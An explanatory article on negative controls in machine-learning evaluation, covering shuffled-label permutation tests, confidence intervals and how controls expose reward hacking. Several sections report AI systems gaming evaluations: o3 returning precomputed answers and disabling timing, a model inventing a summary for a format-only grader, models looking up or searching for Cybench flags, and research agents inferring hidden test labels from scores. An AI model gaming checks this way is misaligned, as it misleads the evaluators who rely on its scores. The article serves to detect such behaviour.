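# Negative controls in machine-learning evaluation: shuffled labels, disabled mechanisms and the detection of reward hacking

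## What a control experiment is and what reward hacking is

A negative control repeats an experiment without the supposed cause of its result. If the result still occurs, something else produced it. Laboratory scientists routinely run such controls, and epidemiologists have adapted the idea to observational data. In machine learning, negative controls help to check whether a higher score reflects a better system. One reason it might not is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its evaluators did not intend.

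In a hypothetical case, a team has a language model that answers 60% of the questions on a test correctly. The team trains the model by a new method, repeats the test and gets 70%. It reports that the method raises accuracy by ten percentage points, but something else might have caused the increase.

The answer depends on how the team used its data. Training data are the examples from which the model learns. Validation data are separate examples that the team uses during development, for instance to decide which version of the model to keep. Because the team keeps the version that scores best on these examples, its validation score tends to overstate how good it is. The team therefore needs a held-out set, which it doesn't use or look at until the final scoring. The 60% is the baseline, the score without the new method. The metric is the rule that turns an answer into a number, here 1 for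 right and 0 for wrong. The 70% is an aggregate metric, the mean of those numbers over, say, 1,000 questions.

The new method may well have produced the 70% mean, but other causes could produce the same score. The new run may have trained for longer, or its training data may have included some test questions. Someone may have tried twenty versions and reported the best held-out score. The program that marks the answers may accept wrong ones that are in the right format.

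### Negative and positive controls

Laboratories that test for viruses use negative controls to deal with this kind of doubt. A PCR test repeatedly copies a chosen stretch of genetic material, and a dye glows as the copies build up. The technician fills some wells of the plate with patients' samples and others with water. The water wells are the negative control and should stay dark. If they glow, *Nucleic Acid and Immunological Diagnostics for SARS-CoV-2*, a review of COVID-19 testing, advises treating the entire set of results as suspect.

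In February 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent its first COVID-19 test kits to state laboratories, and within days several reported that the tests glowed when no virus was present. Lee, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) investigated the kits in *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*. In wells that held water instead of a sample, the component for the viral target N3 glowed 97% of the time, and the component for another target, N1, glowed 2% of the time. The N1 component was contaminated with stray DNA, which carried four single-letter changes that matched a synthetic template made at the CDC at about the same time. The N3 component had a design fault. Two of the test's own ingredients stuck to each other, and the reaction copied the pair. The water wells could show that something was wrong, but sequencing was needed to distinguish the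 two faults.

A broken machine would leave every well dark, so dark water wells alone don't show that the test is working. The technician therefore also runs a positive control, a sample that contains the target and should glow.

Positive controls can fail too, as *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows with small language models. The paper tests whether removing a direction in a model's internal activity harms its prediction of a particular concept. For the positive control, the researchers removed a direction whose removal should cause this harm. Their test detected the effect for 79% of features in one layer of a model and 100% in another. But in two layers of a larger model, the removal harmed prediction of the concept less than it harmed other predictions for 19% of features in one layer and 93% in the other. The researchers did not use the control in those layers.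 Without a dependable effect to detect, a miss would have been weak evidence that the test was faulty.

### What makes a negative control a good one

Epidemiologists usually cannot remove the cause they are studying, because they observe people instead of experimenting on them, so they look for a negative control as a stand-in. A good negative control lacks the causal link under study but shares the sources of bias that might be mistaken for it. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen set out this rule in 2010, and *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) restates it.

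Influenza vaccination gives a standard example. Vaccinated older people die less often during the influenza season, but they may also be healthier to begin with. Jackson and colleagues looked at deaths outside the season, which general health should affect but the vaccine hardly should. The comparison suggested that healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated. Deaths by lightning would have been a poor control because neither the vaccine nor good health prevents them, so the result would have been null whether or not the bias existed.

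Researchers tend to neglect this shared-bias condition. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, only 4.3% of which explained why the control should share the bias of the main comparison. When no suitable treatment is available, *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (2026), a guide for health researchers, suggests creating a synthetic one with no true effect, so that any estimated effect is an error.

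In the invented case, the old model, which scored 60%, is a baseline but not a good negative control, because it differs from the new model in more than the claimed cause. A proper control would train for just as long, on the same data and with the same marking program, and would lack only the ingredient claimed to cause the improvement. The team might switch that ingredient off (a mechanism-disabled control) or randomly reassign the correct answers among the training questions (a shuffled-label control).

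The control also has to go through the whole analysis. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) makes this point about AI-generated findings in science. If the team picked the best of twenty versions of the new model, it must also pick the best of twenty versions of the control. Otherwise the control leaves out the gain from picking the best version.

The same paper puts a number on what a control is worth. Let *C* be the observed success and *T* the claimed explanation. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

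Λ = Pr(*C* | *T*) / Pr(*C* | not *T*),

and the negative control estimates the denominator. Suppose a system picks the right item out of 100 with 90% accuracy. If the control falls to chance, 1%, the ratio is 90. If stray cues let the control succeed 10% of the time, the ratio drops to 9, and the test behaves as though it had ten options instead of a hundred.

Published controls often fall short of this standard. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) audited 25 comparisons from nine studies in which researchers altered or removed a component that carries meaning. In 18 of them, the researchers claimed that the component improves prediction. To support that claim, a control has to remove the component and preserve the remaining information, the input format, the model and the learning procedure. One comparison did so, eleven clearly did not, and six were reported in too little detail to tell. The sample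 is small, and the audit does not estimate how common the problem is.

A control can also remove less than its designers think. *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?* (2026) studies software that ranks lines of code by how likely they are to contain a bug. Its preregistered negative control replaced the learned importance of each feature with a random number between 0 and 1. But each line's score was the largest number among its features, and the largest of *k* such random numbers averages *k*/(*k* + 1), so a line with one feature averaged 0.5 and a line with nine averaged 0.9. The scores had a median rank correlation of 0.97 with the number of features per line, and that number reflects the structure of the code. The researchers reported the control unchanged and added another that shuffled the learned importances among the features.

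### What counts as flat

Suppose the team in the invented case runs a sound control and it scores 62%. Is that a gain?

A model whose true accuracy is 60% will not get exactly 600 of every 1,000 questions right. The standard error, the typical size of the wobble, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. For the difference between two such scores it is about 2.2 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends some 4.3 points either way. A two-point rise falls well inside that. The control is flat, meaning that the noise of the measurement leaves it indistinguishable from the baseline. The ten-point rise is not. (The sum treats the two scores as independent. Using the same questions for both usually narrows the interval, and random variation between training runs widens it.)

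A flat control result does not show that the control's true gain is zero. The interval around its measured two-point gain runs from about −2 to +6, so other causes might still account for more than half of the claimed ten points. With only 100 questions, the interval would be so wide that even a control that scored 70%, reproducing the entire gain, would count as flat. Bots and colleagues therefore want researchers to decide in advance what they will accept as a null result. If the team requires the control to be within two points of the baseline, it needs roughly 4,600 questions to show this, even if the two scores are equal.

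Negative controls can also miss a rare fault. Lee and colleagues found that N3 ingredients from an outside supplier glowed in only 0.5% to 2% of water wells. At a rate of 1%, a single water well misses the fault 99 times in 100, and a plate with 93 of them misses it about two times in five.

Even with more data, a control can show no effect and still miss a bias. Two biases can cancel, as when leaked questions add three points to the control and a formatting bug subtracts three. The control may also lack a bias that the real comparison has. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, add that a small bias in the control can accompany a large one in the main comparison, so even a precise null result may be too reassuring. They conclude that no finite sample can prove that a control's true effect is zero. A control that shows no effect supports the team's claim by making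 particular rival explanations less likely, to the extent that it would have detected them.

### Reward hacking and its neighbours

Reward hacking means raising a measured score in an unintended way, without doing the task the score is meant to measure. The name comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model makes attempts, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and the rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes cases where the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing from cases where the rule is reasonable but the environment has a flaw, such as a bug that lets the system skip the challenge, though the two groups overlap.

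*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3 wrote code that found the correct answer the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and disabled a step needed to time the work properly. The result looked correct and almost infinitely fast.

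METR acknowledges that no one hands out rewards during such a test, but keeps the term because the model probably learned the behaviour in training, where it was rewarded. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, note that some writers restrict "reward hacking" to training and others apply it to any exploited scoring rule. The broader sense is the useful one for evaluation. Their criterion is that the action scores highly and that the model's developers or users did not intend it. In one of their tasks, the file describing an assignment was blank. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read that the marking code checked only the format, then made up a summary of an article it had never seen.

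Three other problems can look much the same from the score alone.

Leakage is information about the test answers reaching the system by a route that would not exist in real use. If 250 of the 1,000 questions in the invented case were in the new training data and the model had memorised their answers, its score would rise from 60% to 70% with no improvement on the other 750. This can happen without the model exploiting anything, but leakage is harder to separate from reward hacking when a system can search for answers itself. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the test logs of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and distinguished "solution contamination", where a model gets hold of the solution, from "grader gaming", where it exploits the scoring. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, at least 0.1% of logs contained a success due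 to contamination and at least 0.2% contained one due to gaming. On an internal cybersecurity benchmark, models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw in at least 4.8% of logs.

Overfitting means learning the peculiarities of particular examples, so that performance drops on new ones. A fresh held-out set usually exposes overfitting, but it may not expose reward hacking, because the same faulty program marks the new answers. One much-cited medical case is hard to classify. A model detected pneumonia partly by recognising scans from hospitals where the disease was more common, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, classes this as reward hacking. The model's method was unintended, but it did not tamper with any scoring, and many researchers would call this a failure to generalise.

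Honest error is the hardest to distinguish from reward hacking. In one METR task, models often used programming operations that the instructions had ruled out, and scored very well. METR could not tell whether the models had learned to break the rule or had forgotten it, so it left the task out of its count of reward hacking. In another task, the model wrongly believed that the answers were available and wrote code to read them. METR counted this attempt, but conceded that it is unclear whether trying to read answers that do not exist is cheating.

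Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by judging a solution against their own intent. *Background*, a page on evaluation cheating from the US standards agency NIST, explains that a solution the evaluator did not intend can make the score measure the wrong thing, whatever the model understood. Asking the model is not a dependable alternative. Although o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten when METR asked whether one of its plans to cheat followed the user's intention, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time, and that some may have misunderstood the rules. A loophole puts models that stick to the intended task at a disadvantage, whether or not the model using it knows it is breaking the rules. That knowledge still matters a great deal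 to anyone deciding how far to trust the model with real work.

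## Why one overall score cannot reveal reward hacking

A system that cheats on some questions can have the same overall score as one that has improved without cheating, so the score alone cannot distinguish them.

### The argument from lost information

The overall score is a mean, and many different sets of right and wrong answers give the same mean. On a test of 100 questions, there are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to get exactly 70 right. The mean doesn't show which 70 were right or how the system arrived at its answers.

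The other premise is that a hack raises the overall score the same way an honest improvement does, by raising the scores on individual questions. The marking program gives a 1 in either case. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) calls any attempt that gets full credit a "surface pass", whether or not the process behind it was valid.

A hack can match the overall score of any honest gain. Suppose a baseline system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. One new system learns a method for solving ten more. Another only memorises the answers to ten questions that the baseline got wrong. Both score 70. On 100 new questions of the same kind, the first system should score about 70 and the second about 60.

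If both systems gained points on the same ten questions, even their question-by-question results would be identical. Looking at individual results therefore helps only when the hack works better on some questions than on others.

This does not mean that a ten-point rise is probably due to reward hacking. If hacking and real improvement would both produce a score of 70, then seeing a 70 does not change the odds between them. A team may have good reason to think that hacking is rare on its test, for instance because it wrote the questions last week and showed them to nobody, but that reason comes from what the team knows about the test, not from the score.

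A mean can also hide large changes during training. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual maths problems while language models trained without an answer key. Each model answered every problem many times and was rewarded for giving its most common answer. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, became less accurate on 53.8% of the problems in the MATH-500 test and newly learned only 0.2% of them. Its overall score still looked stable or slightly better because it had become more consistent on problems it could already solve.

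Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) warned in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* that aggregate metrics limit understanding. According to the Santa Fe Institute, they recommended that researchers release a model's results on every test item so that outsiders can analyse them.

### Equal scores with different amounts of cheating

In July 2026, the security company Dreadnode published an audit that resembles the invented case of the two systems that both score 70. The audit, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), tested 22 models on 23 challenges from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each challenge requires the model to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by exploiting a weakness in a program or a cipher. The scoring checks only whether the flag is right. The models could search the web, and in the baseline condition nobody told them not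 to look up solutions.

The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average. The researchers audited the record of every attempt and found that the models solved only 26.1% of the tasks without any sign of cheating. Of 210 passes, 78 involved cheating, usually a web search for a published solution. Some models searched the machine they were running on for the flag.

Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 of the 23 challenges, but 8, 11 and 15 of those passes, respectively, were clean. Each model tried each challenge only once, and the researchers estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks by chance. The gap between 8 and 11 may therefore be noise, but the gap between 8 and 15 is harder to explain by chance.

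The researchers then repeated the test with an instruction to solve the challenges legitimately. They excluded one model's run because it barely attempted the tasks with this instruction. Among the other 21 models, clean passes rose from 130 without the instruction to 174 with it. The pass rate alone would not have shown this change, because total passes only went from 205 to 204.

That rise also shows that the models could honestly solve more than 26.1% of the tasks, since they solved 36.0% cleanly with the instruction. A model that looks up a solution may have been able to find it unaided, which the audit cannot measure. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a search as cheating if it named the challenge or the competition, even when they could not confirm that the model had downloaded a solution. This is partly why their figure for cheating is so much higher than the 3.4% of successful Cybench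 attempts found in an earlier audit.

### A larger test set

Adding more questions reduces random error but not bias, which is error that always pushes in the same direction. If a flaw in the marking lets a system pass an extra 10% of questions without solving them, a longer test will narrow the confidence interval around the score, but the score will still be ten points too high.

Memorised answers are a partial exception. Ten memorised answers add ten percentage points to the score on a test of 100 questions but only a tenth of a point on a test of 10,000, provided the additional questions have not also leaked.

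The difference between random error and bias also matters in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker decides whether each attempt by a model earns a reward. For programming tasks, the checker is often a set of unit tests, which run the model's program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may stop its progress or make its real performance collapse.

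Unit tests that are too weak cause a third kind of error, in which certain wrong programs pass every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect by training the same small coding model in two ways. Both versions trained on the same 250 Python tasks for the same number of steps, and Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds. Zhang rewarded one version for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a different set of about a hundred per task.

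The version trained on the weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. Zhang then used the larger sets of tests to mark both versions on held-out tasks, and the version trained on the stricter tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided beforehand that a gap below 1.5 points would count as no meaningful loss.

In their table, Gupta and Joshi report this result as "+8.37 training reward, 0.20 held-out". Both figures are differences between the two versions, not improvements over time. On held-out tasks from the same collection, both versions scored between 2.3 and 2.9 points higher than the model they started from.

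A better check on each task removed the 8.37 points, which adding more tasks with equally weak tests would not have done. Zhang could also predict which tasks would be affected by sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model and checking which ones passed the weak tests but failed the stricter ones. On the tasks flagged by this check, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

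This was probably not reward hacking. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests did not grow during training, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes, so the models do not seem to have learned to exploit the tests. The stricter tests also had faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and judged just under half to be actually wrong. The study shows that a weak checker can inflate a score even when the system has not learned to exploit it, and Zhang cautions that a clean overall result is not evidence that the reward is sound.

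### A held-out set

A held-out set is a stronger check, because it would expose the system that memorised ten answers. *SpecBench* (2026) uses a related comparison for coding agents, which are models that write and run programs over many steps. It measures how far an agent's score on the tests it can see overstates the real quality of its program. This gap tends to be smaller for more capable models, but even the strongest have one.

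A held-out set exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on the new examples and the system cannot learn from its held-out scores. Neither condition held in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. In the study, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 researched weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. It is a small-scale stand-in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

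The tasks were to choose the better of two chat replies, to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was right, and to judge whether a program was right. The weak teacher labelled the training examples, with many mistakes, and the strong model learned from those labels. The researchers scored each method by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (strong model's accuracy with the method − weak teacher's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy).

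If the teacher scores 60% and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that brings the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than the teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on the chat task. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined working time and at a cost of about $18,000.

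The agents also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some used patterns in the data in place of the teacher. On the maths task, for example, they chose the most common answer to a problem, which was usually right. On the programming task, they worked out which programs came from the same model and which of those groups tended to be correct. Others ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary. Some trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best on the test. Agents also used the scores they got back to infer some of the hidden test labels. The researchers had not predicted any of these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

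The agents could not see the test labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the scores. The test set had therefore in effect become validation data, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Limiting submissions suppressed the hacks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

The researchers had also prepared an out-of-distribution test for each task, with examples that differed from the training data in source or difficulty. Such tests are often used to expose shortcuts, but methods that exploited patterns in the data also passed the ones for maths and programming. The maths test used problems from a competition called AIME, where the most common answer can also be a good guess.

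Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, states that the company detected the hacked entries and disqualified them. To test whether the results behind the 0.97 score generalised, the researchers applied the two best methods from the chat task to the other tasks, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on programming. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but made the results on programming worse. The researchers also tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

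The PGR of 0.97 on the original test was compatible with both the transfer to maths and programming and the production result. The transfer is good evidence that the best method was not specific to one dataset. The production result is only weak evidence against the method generalising, because the researchers tried just one method and suspect that they drew too weak a signal from the larger model. Anthropic concludes that the agents' methods tend to depend on the particular models and datasets they were developed with.

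### Several metrics

A team can also make hacking harder by using several tests with different weaknesses. In a follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each kind, the agents had to raise the models' scores on three to five benchmarks at once.

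For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that each method closed. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third has an ordinary mean of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent gains nothing by exploiting only some of the benchmarks. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents.

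The precautions seem to have helped. For all ten kinds of behaviour, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

But a geometric mean is still a single number, and a hack that raises every metric in it will raise the mean. Such a hack is more likely when the metrics share a flaw. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of nine AI judges whose errors were so similar that the nine provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

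A combined score can also rise by chance. Chen and colleagues had a monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts, and it flagged 39 as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score from noise. One of these repeats reached the top three on its leaderboard, and nothing in its score distinguished it from a real improvement.

The team learns more by reading the metrics separately than by relying on one overall score. If a model improves on two benchmarks and gets worse on a third, the team can see the difference and look for an explanation.

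### Scores that are too good to be true

The overall score can sometimes reveal a hack. Kouremetis and colleagues describe ImpossibleBench, a set of altered programming tasks that a model can pass only by violating the specification, so any score above zero reveals a shortcut. The program that METR caught o3 writing for a graphics chip was similarly suspicious because it appeared to run almost infinitely fast, which no real program could do.

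A team can sometimes find such a limit in an ordinary test. Suppose the team knows that the answer key is wrong for five of 100 questions. A system that answers every question correctly will score about 95, so a score of 100 suggests that the system has seen the key.

In each of these cases, the evaluators know the highest score that honest work could earn. On most tests nobody knows this. The Cybench average of 41.5% would not have alarmed anyone, although more than a third of the passes behind it involved cheating. A hack that adds a few points to a middling score will rarely stand out. Good work can also look suspicious. A PGR of 0.97, four times what experienced researchers had managed in a week, looks like obvious cheating, but the method behind the agents' best result also scored 0.94 on a different task.

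Evaluators need a second score to measure how much a shortcut contributed to the first. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) defines the distortion as the score a system obtains through the shortcut minus its score on the same task without it. The second score may come from repeating the test under matched conditions, from a version with the shortcut removed, or from a baseline known to be genuine. Without a second score, evaluators may still be able to show that a shortcut existed, but not how many points it added.

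## Shuffled-label controls

A shuffled-label control repeats the whole experiment after randomly reassigning the same labels among the examples. A label is the correct answer attached to an example, such as "ill" or "healthy" for a chest scan. Shuffling breaks the connection between examples and labels that the system is supposed to learn. If the score from the repeated experiment is still high, something other than that connection is producing it.

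### The procedure

Statisticians call the full version of this control a permutation test. For a classifier (a model that sorts examples into classes), the steps are as follows.

1. Run the whole procedure on the real labels and record the score on held-out examples.
2. Shuffle the labels. Each example keeps its inputs but gets a label drawn from the same pile, so the number of examples in each class stays the same.
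3. Rerun the whole procedure from the start, including any choice of features, tuning of settings and selection of the best version.
4. Score the result in the same way.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 *B* times, with a fresh shuffle each time, and count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one.

If that count is *b*, then

p = (1 + *b*) / (*B* + 1).

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if the labels had nothing to do with the inputs. The ones in the formula count the real labelling, which is itself one of the possible labellings. If the labels are meaningless, the real score is as likely as any of the *B* shuffled scores to be the highest, so its chance is 1/(*B* + 1). With 20 shuffles, a real score that beats every shuffled one gives p = 1/21, or about 0.048, however large the margin. A p-value of 0.01 requires at least 99 shuffles.

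Many programs divide *b* by *B* instead, which gives a p-value of zero whenever no shuffled score reaches the real one. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this produces too many false positives. If the labels are meaningless, *b* is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to *B*. A researcher who runs 20 shuffles and accepts any result with *b*/20 ≤ 0.05 will then accept both *b* = 0 and *b* = 1, so the false positive rate is 2 in 21, or 9.5%, instead of 5%.

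The mistake does more harm when there are many tests. In one of their examples, a laboratory tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and the usual corrections for multiple testing leave a p-value of zero unchanged. A team that compares thousands of versions of a model could have the same problem.

The shuffles also have to be random. Some researchers have used only "balanced" shuffles, which move exactly half of each class into the other, because a random shuffle can by chance leave most labels unchanged. Hemerik and Goeman (2020), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, explain that this tends to produce far too many false positives. The test treats the real labelling as an ordinary member of the set of shuffles, but balanced shuffles exclude it.

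### Training scores and test scores

Shuffling the labels should lower only the model's score on held-out data. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues showed this in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They gave random labels to the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and trained standard image-recognition networks on them. The networks still reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures, because they were large enough to memorise every label. On new pictures they were right about one time in ten, the same rate as guessing.

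The result surprised many researchers, who had assumed that networks do well on new pictures partly because they cannot fit arbitrary labels. Since they can, a high training score in a shuffled-label control is no cause for alarm.

If a language model already knows something about the task, its score after training on shuffled labels should be compared with its score before training rather than with chance. In the earlier invented example, the model scored 60% before the new training and 70% after it. If the team repeats the training with shuffled answers, the score may stay near 60%, or drop if the wrong answers do damage, but it should not rise to 70%. A score of 68% on the shuffled run would mean most of the gain came from something other than the correct answers, such as practice with the question format. Training on random rewards can raise a score in a similar way.

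### Chance level under class imbalance

The score from guessing on a question with two possible answers depends on how common each answer is, and is 50% when they are equally common. If 90 of 100 scans are healthy, a model that always answers "healthy" scores 90%, however the labels are shuffled. A model that has learned only the proportions, and answers "ill" at random one time in ten, scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, on average.

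The evaluators don't need to work out which of these applies, because the shuffled runs have the same imbalance and will show the right chance level. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis, 2026) makes this point about its own version of the test, noting that imbalance can inflate the accuracy but inflates the shuffled scores too. Evaluators who want a fixed reference point can use balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, which averages 50% for both of these models.

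### Shuffling within groups

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of scans from two hospitals, and 80% of patients at one are ill but only 20% at the other. A model that recognises only the hospital can reach 80% accuracy. If the evaluators shuffle all the labels together, about 50% of scans from each hospital will be labelled ill, so accuracy on the shuffled labels will drop to about 50% and the model will pass the test.

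The evaluators should instead shuffle the labels separately within each hospital. Each hospital then keeps its own proportion of ill patients, and the model that recognises hospitals scores 80% on the shuffled labels too. A higher score on the real labels than on the shuffled ones would now be evidence that the model has learned more than how to recognise the hospital.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of shuffle. It examines when, during training, the part of a language model that turns internal activity into words begins to reflect categories of meaning, such as nouns for animals. Words in a category may also resemble each other in frequency or length, so one of its controls shuffles the category labels only among words that are similar in such respects.

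### Shuffling whole groups

Sometimes all the examples in a group share a label. Wadduwage and colleagues describe researchers who photograph thousands of bacteria to predict resistance to an antibiotic, but grow them all from a few dozen samples. Every bacterium in a sample has the same label. If pictures from one sample are in both the training set and the held-out set, a model can identify the sample from an irrelevant detail and predict the label it learned for that sample.

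If a model only recognises which sample each picture came from, shuffling the labels picture by picture hides this fault. Each sample then has a mixture of labels, so recognising the sample no longer helps. The shuffled scores drop to chance, and the real score looks excellent by comparison. Wadduwage and colleagues therefore shuffle the labels of whole samples. Each sample still has a single label, though perhaps the wrong one, so a model that only recognises samples scores as well as before.

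An experiment with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, illustrates this. The digits 0 to 4 are labelled "treated" and 5 to 9 "untreated", but the pictures are left unchanged. A model tells the two classes apart with high accuracy, but it can also learn other ways of dividing the digits, so the accuracy is no evidence of a treatment. When the "treated" digits are rotated by about 45 degrees, the real labels stand out from the shuffled ones.

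When there are few groups, there are few ways to shuffle their labels. Hemerik and Goeman discuss an experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher, who tested whether a woman could taste if the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. She had eight cups, four of each kind, which can be arranged in 70 orders, so she had a 1 in 70 chance of getting them all right by guessing. With six bacterial samples, three of each kind, there are only 20 arrangements. Swapping every label usually gives the same accuracy, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, however many pictures there are.

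### What a low p-value means

A low p-value is evidence that the inputs and labels are related and that the classifier has learned some of that relation. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) point out in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* that comparing a classifier's accuracy with chance indirectly tests whether two groups differ at all, a method neuroscientists often use on brain recordings. They show that, for normally distributed data and a simple linear classifier, this test is as good as the best possible one up to a constant factor. A researcher with little data may still prefer a direct test.

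A low p-value is weak evidence that a classifier is accurate. Arias, Arratia and Duarte-López (2017), in *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests*, ran 2,331 experiments with eight kinds of classifier on 65 datasets. They compared the permutation p-value with the F-score, a common measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. In 182 experiments, the p-value was 0.045 or less but the F-score was below 0.5. These classifiers had probably learned something, but not enough to be of much use.

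A middling F-score is a poor guide to whether a classifier has learned. Of the 950 experiments with a score from 0.5 up to 0.9, 459 had a good p-value and 471 had a p-value above 0.2, which is no evidence of learning. Some of these high p-values are by design, because one of the eight classifiers always predicts the most common class. Arias and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary.

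Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, studied this label test alongside another that shows more about how a classifier works. The second test keeps the labels in place and shuffles each feature's values within each class. This preserves the connection between each feature and the class but destroys any connection between features.

Suppose people have a disease exactly when two genes are both active or both inactive. Each gene is active in half of the ill people and half of the healthy ones, so neither is informative without the other. A classifier that uses the pair can score 100%. Shuffling each gene's values independently within the ill group and within the healthy group lowers the score to about 50%. A classifier whose score does not drop in this test can still easily pass the shuffled-label test, but it gains nothing from combinations of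 features, and a simpler one may do as well.

### Choosing features before cross-validation

A permutation test can also reveal a mistake in the evaluation, provided the researcher repeats the mistake with the shuffled labels. The classic example occurs in cross-validation, a way of getting held-out scores from a small dataset. The researcher divides the data into, say, five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out. The mistake is to use all the labels to pick the most promising features before dividing the data, because the labels of the held-out examples then influence the model.

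In *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman simulate 50 samples in two equal classes, with 5,000 features that are pure noise, so no classifier can have a true error rate below 50%. They use all 50 samples to select the 100 features that correlate best with the labels, and then cross-validate a classifier that gives each sample the class of the most similar training sample. The average cross-validated error over 50 simulations is 3%.

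A rough calculation shows how this can happen. With 50 samples, the correlation between a random feature and the labels has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Among 5,000 such features, about 100 will have a correlation above 0.33 or below -0.33. The researcher selects these features, and their correlation with the labels extends to the samples that are later held out. Each feature predicts the labels only weakly, but all 100 together predict them almost perfectly.

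In lecture slides, Hastie (2005) describes a similar case in which 200 features are chosen from 20,000 genes and the estimated error can be zero. The problem persists with somewhat larger samples. *A Case Study* gives an example with 150 samples and 10,000 random features, in which the 300 best-looking features separate the two classes perfectly.

Suppose the researcher in the textbook simulation runs a shuffled-label control but keeps the 100 features chosen with the real labels. Those features have no connection with the shuffled labels, so the shuffled runs score about 50%. The real run's 97% accuracy is higher than every shuffled score, so a test with 99 shuffles gives p = 0.01 even though the data are pure noise.

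If the researcher instead chooses 100 new features after every shuffle, the shuffled runs also score about 97%. This is close to the real score, so the researcher can see that something is wrong with the evaluation.

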